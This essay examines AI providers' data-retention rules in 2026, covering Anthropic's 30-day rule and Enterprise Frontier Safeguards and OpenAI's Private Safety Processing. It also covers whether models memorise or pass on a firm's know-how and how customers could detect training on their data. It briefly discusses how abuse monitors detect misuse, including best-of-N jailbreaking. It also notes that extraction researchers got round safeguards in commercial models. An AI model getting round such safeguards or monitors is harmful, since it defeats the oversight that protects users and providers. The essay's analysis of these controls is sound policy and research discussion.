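Anthropic says that by default none of its personnel can read the conversations it keeps under its rules for its most capable models. If its software flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic's general policy also allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, well past the usual deletion date.

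OpenAI says in its list of subcontractors that outside firms may process flagged content to help it with reviews, and that their platform keeps samples only while a review lasts.

These limits protect an ordinary claims file fairly well, because little in it would look dangerous. They give less protection to a security company that tests clients' systems for weaknesses. Its normal work resembles an attack, so automated systems are more likely to flag the prompts that contain its expertise.

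#### Attackers

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

A breach at a supplier can do less harm if the supplier holds less data. In November 2025, OpenAI told API customers that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company whose software OpenAI used on its website for developers. The attacker obtained details such as names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said the stolen data included no prompts or answers, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

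Zero retention would not have kept the attacker from getting those names, because it covers prompts and answers rather than account details. But it would have helped a great deal in a case like DeepSeek's, because an intruder cannot read conversations the provider no longer has.

#### Courts

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 it argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence by deleting conversations. That May, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had deleted.

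The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. OpenAI therefore had to keep the deleted prompts of businesses that had bought the Team version or used the API on ordinary terms. Their contracts did not prevent this, because OpenAI had always reserved the right to keep data when the law required it.

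OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, although it kept a limited set of records from the preceding months. In a separate ruling, upheld in January 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not publish anyone's prompts or give competitors access to them. But it did require OpenAI to keep data indefinitely that it had promised to delete within 30 days, even though the customers were not parties to the lawsuit.

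### The exceptions to "zero"

OpenAI keeps some data even from customers with ZDR. It retains images flagged as possible child abuse for manual review. To save computation when prompts repeat, it may also keep an encrypted intermediate form of them for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed them. If the model uses another company's tools, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives.

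ZDR does not cover some functions, so a customer that uses them may leave data in storage even with the setting switched on. These include OpenAI's services for hosting agents, storing conversations and files, processing requests in batches, fine-tuning a model and running evaluations. A company fine-tunes a model by supplying examples of good work, and Singh thought evaluations might reveal more than any other material. Both can stay in OpenAI's storage until the company deletes them.

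OpenAI also distinguishes customer content from metadata that its software derives from that content, such as a classifier's rating of a prompt. ZDR keeps the content out of the abuse logs, but OpenAI doesn't promise to discard the ratings too. However, OpenAI would learn almost nothing about insurance from a record that a prompt was harmless.

### Anthropic's rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave approved partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic required prompts and answers from both to be kept for at least 30 days, wherever customers used the models, including on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

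The rule changed little for customers on ordinary terms, because Anthropic already stored their prompts. It mainly affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). The analyst firm Forrester told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that using the new models would void a ZDR agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. Organisations could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. To use the new ones on Anthropic's own platform, they had to turn on retention for each workspace, and on Microsoft's cloud they had to set up a separate subscription. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the data was also stored, but it stayed in that company's cloud.

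Forrester added that the 30 days matched a period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and concluded that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. The connection is weak, because the order was about access to models, and a shared number of days is no evidence that officials would see customers' prompts.

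*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no count. Its only named example is the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private questions. The foundation refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would expose the questions. Its reason was unusually strong, since a developer that has seen a test can prepare its next model for it. Companies that write their own private evaluations have the same problem to a lesser degree.

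In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could lose business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still called the rule essential. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted the prompts for training, because a company looking for training data would hardly start with the customers most likely to leave over it. According to Forrester, Anthropic had also ruled out using the prompts for training or anything else unrelated to safety.

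The competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to continue ZDR. OpenAI named no rival in the post, but complained of "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal read the post as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to test the system.

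A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this, and on 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and a new model, Fable 5.1. Until the safeguards were ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* recounts that Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the file-storage company Box, had predicted a change on an earnings call because Anthropic would "see it in the revenue". OpenAI's post may have hurried the announcement, but it can't have started the work, because eight members of a security group for large financial firms had already spent months on the design with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic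 says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Customers of that size evidently have some power over a provider's terms.

### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose a thief steals one of Draftwell's access keys and uses it to plan the break-in that Houze described. On Monday the thief asks about weaknesses in a bank's software, and on Thursday about remote access.

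With zero data retention (ZDR) and Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's model answers each request, but OpenAI keeps no copy. The prompts and answers go into storage that Draftwell controls. OpenAI's automated system later analyzes related conversations together, detects the connection between Monday's and Thursday's, and raises an alert.

Draftwell then receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff don't get the conversations, even after a flag. Draftwell can look them up in its own records, discover the theft, and send OpenAI whatever evidence supports its case. If the system has mistaken honest security work for an attack, Draftwell can appeal with evidence, but it may then have to reveal the material it wanted to keep private.

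In August OpenAI was also developing a version for customers that don't want to run the storage themselves. OpenAI would store the encrypted content, the customer would control the keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's design begins similarly. Draftwell can keep its activity data in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems then examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud company bills Draftwell for storing the data and moving it in and out.

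The flag goes to Draftwell, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic says none of its own human reviewers need to be involved. This mattered to banks, hospitals and law firms, which often work under rules about who may see certain records. But customers have to opt in to storage, keys and fully automated review separately, so a customer that only moved its data might still have Anthropic's reviewers involved.

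Anthropic is less clear than OpenAI about what it learns itself. A flag sent to the customer works well against a thief, because Draftwell also wants to catch the thief, but it doesn't help if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic presumably also gets some signal that would let it cut off such a customer, but it doesn't describe one in its announcement.

Accounts also differ on how long customers must keep the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before the formal announcement, predicted that the 30-day minimum would remain. The Stack reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

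In both designs, a promise that employees can't see the prompts doesn't mean that the provider's systems can't. The provider's scanner can't recognise a plot in encrypted text, so it has to decrypt the prompts wherever they are. The customer has to trust that the scanner reports only what it should.

In the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposed reducing that trust by combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Remote attestation lets the chip prove to an outsider which program it is running. Together they would let Draftwell release its keys only to a scanner it had approved. Tetali listed software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Attackers change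 their methods, so the provider must keep changing the scanner, and each new version would need the customer's approval.

### What customers could get by late 2026

In late November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its controls for API customers, subject to approval and technical requirements. Anthropic was further behind. Its *Covered Models* still said Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "will roll out in phases", and the request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing it does not guarantee access. The 30-day rule therefore remained the default for Anthropic's best models, including Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The temporary zero-retention option also covered Fable 5.2, but only for eligible customers' internal applications and some approved products, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it.

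| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and answers | Can the provider's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's temporary ZDR | Nobody at Anthropic after processing | No stored copy to read |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it opts in | Not if the customer opts in to fully automated review |
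| OpenAI's API default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Yes, in reviews for abuse |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Only what the customer shares, and images flagged as possible child abuse |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it, apart from flagged images |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Yes, for flagged content |

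The last two rows qualify the promise OpenAI made in August. OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers if it tells them in writing beforehand. Under Private Retention, it then stores their content on infrastructure it manages. It may impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and may then keep flagged content and have people read it.

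OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are therefore more alike than their August announcements suggested. Both companies can require retention for a new model even if a customer already has a zero-retention arrangement. Anthropic required it for all customers and then made exceptions, whereas OpenAI's clauses let it require retention from individual customers. A bank might prefer OpenAI's approach, because an honest bank is unlikely to be singled out. But the bank can't be certain that its current terms will apply to the next model.

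### How much does detection need to keep?

The case for retaining some data is very strong. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something. In Gogia's view, the two companies differed over how much raw content they needed in addition to the warning signals.

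Whether a provider needs stored prompts depends on the attack. It could catch best-of-N jailbreaking without them by counting how often it has refused each account. Refusal counts would not catch Houze's example, because no provider would have refused either question. A system could write a short label for every conversation and compare the labels, but when writing each label it would have to know which details would matter later.

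Full records are most valuable against new methods of abuse. If Anthropic learns of a new trick, it can search the previous weeks' records for other people who used it. It could not do this with only labels written before anyone knew what to look for. Human reviewers also help. Microsoft warns Azure customers that detecting abuse "may be less accurate" without them.

None of this requires the provider to hold the records itself. A scanner can search last month's prompts in Draftwell's storage as well as in Anthropic's, if Draftwell has kept them and gives the scanner access. Anthropic implicitly conceded this for most business customers when it changed its design. Holding the records still helps the provider when the customer is the suspect, because a guilty customer has reason to delete them. It is also simpler when one attacker works through several companies' accounts, because the provider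 has to compare records that belong to different owners. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in the months before September. But its announcement has no figures for how many attacks it caught only because it had kept 30 days of prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much the June rule improved safety.

The new designs also move work and risk to the customer. Draftwell has to investigate the alerts, secure the storage and pay for it. It will also own a record of everything its staff asked the model, which might not have existed under plain zero retention. In American civil cases, a company generally has to hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". If a rival sued Draftwell, the rival's lawyers would certainly ask for the record. As of August, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had addressed whether somebody suing them could obtain it too.

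Northmoor's software vendor makes most of these choices, and "customer-controlled storage" could mean the vendor's cloud account. Anthropic says it is working to let companies that build on its models pass the new controls on to their own business customers. Forrester pointed out that a vendor can switch to a more capable model overnight. If Northmoor's vendor had zero retention and turned on Fable 5 under the standard rule, copies of Northmoor's claims would be kept for 30 days from then on, even though Northmoor hadn't changed a setting or signed anything.

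## Whether a model can absorb one firm's know-how and pass it to rivals

Suppose a provider did train its next model on a year of Northmoor's claims, including the handlers' corrections, and other insurers then rented the model. They could gain in two ways. The model might repeat Northmoor's text and give a rival a settlement note or a page of fraud guidelines. Or it might assess water damage better because it had been trained on thousands of cases in which a handler spotted that the swelling was older than the leak.

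The model could hurt Northmoor more by passing on the skill than by repeating confidential text. A rival would have to go looking for the text, and Northmoor would recognise it if it surfaced. The skill would reach every insurer that used the model, including those that had never heard of Northmoor, and the answers would contain no sentence that Northmoor could identify as its own. The provider could plausibly say that the model had learned the skill from surveyors' manuals.

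Chavez argues that the AI labs have already trained on most of the public internet, and that their best path to continued dominance is now "know-how, not data". That may be a fair guess about what the labs want, but it doesn't establish whether a model can absorb one firm's know-how.

### How much text models repeat

Researchers say that a model has memorised a text if they can get it to reproduce the text almost word for word. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Counting only long stretches of nearly identical text, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They first had to get round safeguards in the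 Anthropic and OpenAI models. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their attempts recovered 10% or less.

These models are now old, but the study shows that a commercial model can hold a very long text nearly intact. Northmoor's files would be much harder to extract than *Harry Potter*. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised, and passages from a famous book appear all over the web. They also started each attempt with the book's opening words, whereas a rival insurer wouldn't know how Northmoor's settlement notes begin.

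The number of copies matters because each time a text comes up in training, the model's weights shift slightly to make that text easier to predict. Later training on other material can undo a single shift, but a hundred shifts in the same direction add up.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization by training pairs of models that were identical except that one model's training data also included inserted passages, biographies and test questions, some of them once and some up to 256 times. In a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), trained on 100 billion tokens, a sensitive statistical test detected the inserted Wikipedia passages at four copies, but the model recalled passages word for word only at 16. The same number of copies left a weaker trace when the training data contained five times as much other text. In a smaller model, texts that appeared only in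 the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout.

Commercial models train on far more text than this, which should further reduce the effect of a single claims file. But they are also much larger, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text after fewer copies, so these results don't establish how many copies would be safe for a commercial model. Even a single copy can affect a model's answers. On three of the sets of test questions, the models' accuracy improved on questions they had seen just once.

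*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that models seldom memorise text that is rarely duplicated. One reason is that models have limited capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models for *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold about 675 megabytes, however much text it had seen. The models memorised until they were full, and as the researchers added more data, they kept less of any particular text and began to generalise. This makes a model less likely to repeat a firm's text, but it is less reassuring about whether the model could learn the firm's skills.

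#### Which parts of Northmoor's files would repeat

Fine-tuning is riskier than the main training run because it uses a small set of examples and comes at the end of training. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that whether a model memorises a passage during fine-tuning depends on how much of the passage recurs elsewhere in the data. The test data included emails from the energy company Enron, many of which share headers, disclaimers and forwarded text. At Northmoor, the passages that recur are mostly the standard paragraphs of its letters, which its policyholders already have, while the handler's remark about the kitchen floor appears only once.

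The exception is text that is sent repeatedly. Northmoor's vendor sends the same standing instructions with every request, perhaps with the same few past settlements as examples, and Draftwell's agent resends its accumulated record at each step. Training on raw requests would therefore repeat some of the most carefully written material thousands of times. Developers routinely remove duplicates before training, which would help a great deal if they caught these repeats.

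Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a model memorised the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models also reproduce text they never trained on, if it is predictable enough. Researchers therefore have to compare the result with results for similar text from outside the training data. Tests can also miss memorised text. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a text that doesn't appear in a model's most likely answer may still come out after repeated attempts.

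### When the logic survives without the words

With software, researchers can look for something between repetition and skill, because they can run two programs and see whether they do the same thing. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues did this with four open models in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). From the training data, they picked functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) with logic that an author might want to protect, such as business rules. They gave each model the opening lines of a function and had it write the rest. Then they ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and counted a match if at least 80% of the results agreed. To rule out lucky guesses, they also required that an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that batch of code, fail the same test.

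Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed while looking substantially different from the original. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced the same logic in a completely restructured program. For the largest model, comparing the text alone would have missed 92% of the functions that the researchers caught by running them. If Draftwell searched a rival's code for its own lines, it could miss most copying of this kind.

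The rates are low, and some matches may not be copying, because the later versions had also trained on other material and may simply have become better at programming. The study also found that models absorbed logic mainly when the data contained many variants of it. The Python functions that the largest model reproduced in new wording had 83 near-equivalents on average, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. A model is therefore much more likely to absorb Draftwell's routine for converting millimetres to inches, which nobody would pay for, than its one original algorithm. But an agent's record may contain dozens of drafts of that algorithm as engineers revise it, and those drafts could act as the variants.

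How much a model memorises also depends on how the provider uses the data. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google, 2024) reports that a small model memorised 17.6% of a set of code examples when trained on them directly. The model memorised 0.9% when the researchers used the examples only to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and used those scores to train the main model. Two other models memorised between 18% and 20% when trained with a method that learns from people's preferences without a reward model.

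Pappu and colleagues suggest that companies could use sensitive or proprietary data to train reward models, since the main model reproduces so little of it. This might not reassure Northmoor, because a reward model trained on its corrections would favour answers its handlers would approve of, and would pass this preference to the main model without the text. The experiment measured how much text the main model reproduced, but not how much of the handlers' judgement it learned.

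### A tool trained on the best workers

The best evidence that a model can pass on workplace skill comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 human agents who answered technical questions for a large American software company. An outside AI firm supplied a tool that read each chat and suggested replies. The AI firm had built the tool on one of OpenAI's GPT models and fine-tuned it on the software company's past chats. It labelled those chats by outcome and marked the ones handled by top performers, so that the tool would favour how those agents worked.

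The software company gave agents access to the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents who had the tool did as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six.

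Several findings suggest that the tool spread the best workers' practices. It helped weak agents most and strong ones hardly at all, as one would expect if it was suggesting the strong agents' own methods. Less skilled agents began to word their chats more like skilled ones. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still did better than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

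But the study didn't compare this tool with one built on the same GPT model without the top performers' chats. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and wrote to American customers, and the tool improved their English. A general model could have done that without any information about how this company's best agents work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence from the agents' wording suggestive.

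The study also covers a single firm. Some of the agents worked for outsourcing contractors, so the practices may have crossed from one employer to another, but all of them answered questions about the same company's products. The same chats would have helped a rival software company only if what made the top agents good also works elsewhere. That is plausible for some of their habits, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Other knowledge was specific to the product. A rival's agents would not need to know, for example, whether a customer who cannot track employees' hours on business trips has a fault to fix or needs to buy the premium version.

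*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers. This adds evidence from a second firm, but the study didn't track whether know-how passed from one firm to another either.

In the call-centre study, the top agents gained nothing from a tool that depended on their chats. Over time they followed its suggestions more often, even though this made their work slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the tool will have fewer original answers to learn from, and ask whether workers should be paid for the data they provide. A company whose corrections improved a shared model could ask the same question.

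### Learning from what users accept

Cursor, which sells a code editor, has described how it trains its Tab model on users' reactions. As a programmer types, the model suggests the next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or ignore. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

In Cursor's simplified description of the training, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which comes to *p* − 0.25. So the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a one-in-four chance of being accepted. Within two hours, Cursor releases a new version and collects the user reactions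 it needs for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor produced these figures about its own product and doesn't say in the post which customers' reactions went into them. Still, this is a clear example of users' behaviour improving a product for everyone who buys it. Each reaction carries very little information, and much of what the model learned seems to be when not to make a suggestion. The model can improve this way without showing one customer's code to another. Northmoor's correction from £6,400 to £2,100 would give a model more information than a keystroke does, because it includes the right answer.

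### Learning for one customer or for all

Whether such learning helps rivals depends on whether it improves the product for other customers or only for the customer whose data was used. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish across-user learning, in which a firm pools different customers' data, from within-user learning, in which it learns from one customer's repeated use. In their examples, reported by the insurance trade publication Canadian Underwriter (2020), Google Maps predicts traffic better for every driver as more drivers use it, while the music service Pandora mainly used a listener's tastes to improve that listener's own stations.

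The same corrections can support either kind of learning. If Northmoor's vendor stores them and includes them only in Northmoor's later prompts, only Northmoor gets better assessments. This may make it harder for Northmoor to leave the vendor, but it doesn't help its competitors. If the vendor or the provider trains a shared model on the corrections, every insurer that uses it benefits. Nadella's warning and the fear of helping rivals apply only to this learning across users. Evidence that a product "learns from its customers" doesn't show which kind of learning takes place.

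It also matters whether "customer" means an individual agent or the whole company. In the call-centre study, the tool learned from the best agents and passed what it learned to the others. That learning stayed within one customer, the software company, which kept the benefit. If the AI firm had used the same chats to tune a tool for a competitor, the learning would have spread from one company to another.

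Hagiu and Wright are mainly interested in how a seller gains an advantage over other sellers. Their examples tend to involve customers who have little to lose from each other's gains, such as drivers using Google Maps. An insurer, however, would mind if a competitor got better at spotting false claims, a problem much older than AI.

### Rivals that share an adviser

Consultants, auditors and bankers have always learned things from one client that would interest another. Baccara (2005), in *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms*, notes that management consultants openly sell some of this knowledge. They call it "best practices" and typically compile it from what they have seen at several clients, with the names removed.

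In Baccara's model, firms invest in technology that cuts their costs, and each decides whether to do a routine task itself or hire a contractor. A contractor learns the client's technology on the job and may then sell what it has learned or accidentally leak some of it to other firms. If contractors can't control leaks, the market divides into technologically advanced firms, which never outsource, and backward firms, which always do. If contractors have complete control, every firm invests in its own technology and outsources safely. No firm waits to buy a rival's technology, because the contractor would charge its full value.

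In the intermediate case, where contractors have a little control, a market for clients' information appears, and a single contractor ends up running it because of the clients' own choices. If several contractors knew the technology, they would undercut each other and the technology would spread further, so a firm that has to confide in a contractor prefers one that will keep the price high.

A provider that trained on its customers' work and sold the same model to everyone would resemble the contractor who inadvertently leaks information, since it would charge rivals nothing extra for Northmoor's methods. By Baccara's reasoning, the most advanced firms would then keep their work away from hosted models. Baccara cites consistent research showing that drug companies are more likely to contract out clinical trials that mostly involve handling data, and to give trials that depend on knowledge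 to their own teams. But Baccara's model assumes that a contractor learns the technology as soon as it is hired, which is what the AI providers deny. It therefore can't be used to determine whether leakage happens, only what would follow if it did.

Asker and Ljungqvist (2008), in *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, tested whether companies behave as if they fear that a shared investment bank will pass their information to rivals. A company that issues shares or bonds has to tell its bank a great deal. Using American deals from 1975 to 2003, they found that banks rarely served more than one of the largest firms in an industry. Because that could have been coincidence, they also looked at mergers between banks that left rivals sharing a bank. Clients in that position became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch banks.

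They might have switched because a bank with two similar clients is busy or has conflicting loyalties. To separate these motives from fear of leaks, Asker and Ljungqvist looked at industries that the government had deregulated. Two electricity companies in separate regions have nothing to hide from each other until the law lets them compete. Such firms didn't mind sharing a bank before deregulation, but began to avoid it once they became rivals. A company issuing shares was about 55% less likely to choose a bank that posed a risk of leaking to a rival than one that did not. The version published in 2010 adds that the wish to avoid sharing a bank substantially affected how much companies invested.

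This is good evidence that firms take the danger seriously enough to give up a bank with experience of their industry, but it doesn't show that the banks leaked anything. It is also harder to avoid sharing an AI provider than a bank. Large companies could generally find a bank that didn't work for their competitors, but only a few providers sell the most capable models, and they sell them to everyone. Many rivals now share a provider. They may trust its promises more than they trusted bankers' discretion, or they may think the models are worth the risk, but we can't tell which from their choice alone.

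### Know-how that does not travel

Much of a firm's know-how may be of little use to anyone else, even if a model absorbs it.

A model can learn tacit know-how, which people have but can't fully explain. This weakens the common reassurance that a firm's most valuable know-how is safe because nobody can put it into words. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that machine learning works from examples, so nobody has to state the rule. A claims handler who can't say why a floor looks wrong still leaves an example by changing the figure. Tacit knowledge is safer when the reason for a decision goes unrecorded. If the handler smells old damp in a kitchen or hears a policyholder hesitate on the phone, the model gets only the reduced payment and may draw the wrong lesson from it.

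Local knowledge, such as the support agent's knowledge of the premium version or Northmoor's dealings with particular builders, is better protected because copying it doesn't help rivals. Training on a few specific cases also may not produce a general skill. When Wei and colleagues put test questions into the training data, the models got better at those questions but mostly no better at new questions of the same type, and on one test they got worse. They suspect the models had too few examples to generalise from. Northmoor's forty thousand corrections might be enough, though none of the experiments discussed here tried anything similar with a real firm's records.

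Some know-how also goes out of date, so its value to a rival depends on how quickly the rival gets it. Jackson and colleagues say that most providers train on fixed sets of data and release a new model every few months. By the time a new model came out, Northmoor's knowledge of this spring's repair prices would be worth little, and fraudsters who had noticed which claims it rejected would have changed their stories. Its knowledge of how water swells oak boards would still be useful. Cursor's two-hour cycle shows that the delay could become much shorter.

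The last difficulty is that any one firm may add little to what the model learns. Hagiu and Wright write that executives who expect customer data to give them an unbeatable edge are "usually wrong", in an article summarised in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*. In their analysis, the advantage depends partly on how much each further batch of data improves the product. If the improvements soon become small, a model that has already learned from ten insurers will gain little from Northmoor, and Northmoor's rivals will gain little from its corrections. But Northmoor couldn't then protect its lead by refusing to share, because the model would learn to date a water stain from the insurers that agreed.

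## Whether a customer can find out that its data was used

Dinneen and Vagle pointed out that a provider might break its promise not to train on business content if it expected to gain more than it would have to pay. The expected cost depends on the chance of getting caught. If a breach would cost a provider £100 million but was discovered only one time in fifty, the expected cost would be £2 million, which is little to a company that spends billions on its models. So the value of the promise depends partly on whether Northmoor could ever find out that its claims had been used to train a model.

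People inside the provider would know if a customer's data was used, and they sometimes tell outsiders. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents to report that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. But Northmoor can't count on a leak, so it would want its own way of finding out.

### Testing a model for a text

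Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training on a text makes a model slightly better at predicting it, so the tester gives the model the text and measures how well it predicts each word. If the predictions are unusually good, the text was probably in the training data.

It is hard to tell which of a model's predictions are suspicious. Any model trained on business letters can predict most of "Thank you for notifying us of your claim", whether or not it was trained on Northmoor's version. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that simple tests raise many false alarms because they confuse memorised text with text that is easy to predict. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, since text that is merely easy to predict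 should be easy for both. In a test using Wikipedia articles and GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the method identified 66.3% of the texts used in training and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. An earlier method identified 17.5% at the same rate of false alarms.

Those conditions were favourable because fine-tuning leaves a strong trace and the researchers had the earlier version of the model. Texts from a model's main training run are much harder to detect. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that existing methods barely beat random guessing in most settings. The models had trained on a huge amount of text and seen most of it only about once.

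A company with many documents can tolerate more errors than these figures suggest. Suppose Northmoor tests 10,000 settlement notes with a method as good as the one tried on GPT-2. If the provider trained on none of them, the test will flag about 100. If it trained on all of them, the test will flag about 6,600, which is easy to tell apart from 100. But if it trained on only 50, the test will flag about 133, and Northmoor would need to be sure that the test would have flagged about 100 of its notes, and not 130, if the provider had trained on none.

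### Why a fair test is hard to arrange

To find the normal number, Northmoor needs notes that the model has certainly not trained on but that otherwise resemble the ones in question. Notes written after the model's release can't have been in its training data, but they mention new prices, storms and products. This makes them harder for the model to predict, so the older notes look memorised by comparison. Duan and colleagues found that such a gap in dates explained some of the apparent successes of earlier tests. Northmoor could instead use notes on claims that it never sent to a model, but those may be the simple claims that handlers settled in five minutes.

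In *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that strong evidence would require knowing how the same model would behave if it had not trained on the text. Finding out would mean training a second model without the text, which only the developer could do and which would be extremely expensive.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly and two co-authors did try a test on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They adapted a quiz in which the model has to pick the real passage from a set that includes paraphrases. *Did GPT-4o Train on O'Reilly Books?* reports that the model could identify verbatim excerpts from dozens of O'Reilly's paywalled books, and infers that OpenAI had probably trained on them. O'Reilly has an obvious interest in the answer. Even if the inference is right, it doesn't show how the books reached OpenAI, since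 pirated copies of technical manuals are easy to find. Northmoor would have the same problem with a positive result. Its notes could have come from the business service, its software vendor or a handler's personal account, and only some of those routes would involve a broken promise.

There are also practical obstacles. Many tests need the probability that the model gives to each word, and providers often restrict access to these probabilities. The version of the model from before the suspected training may also be unavailable. To run the test, Northmoor has to send the provider the notes it wants to protect.

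The result would also concern only the text. It would not show whether the model had learned the handlers' judgement through a reward model, because training that way leaves little of the wording in the model.

### Planted marker texts

A company can solve the problem of comparison by planning ahead. Draftwell could generate 1,000 nonsense sentences by the same random procedure, pick one at random to put in the comments of its code, and keep the other 999 secret. When a new model came out, Draftwell would measure how well the model predicted each sentence. If the model had never trained on Draftwell's code, the planted sentence would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the best predicted. Zhang and colleagues regard this kind of ranking as one of the few sound tests, because the random draw guarantees the rate of false alarms.

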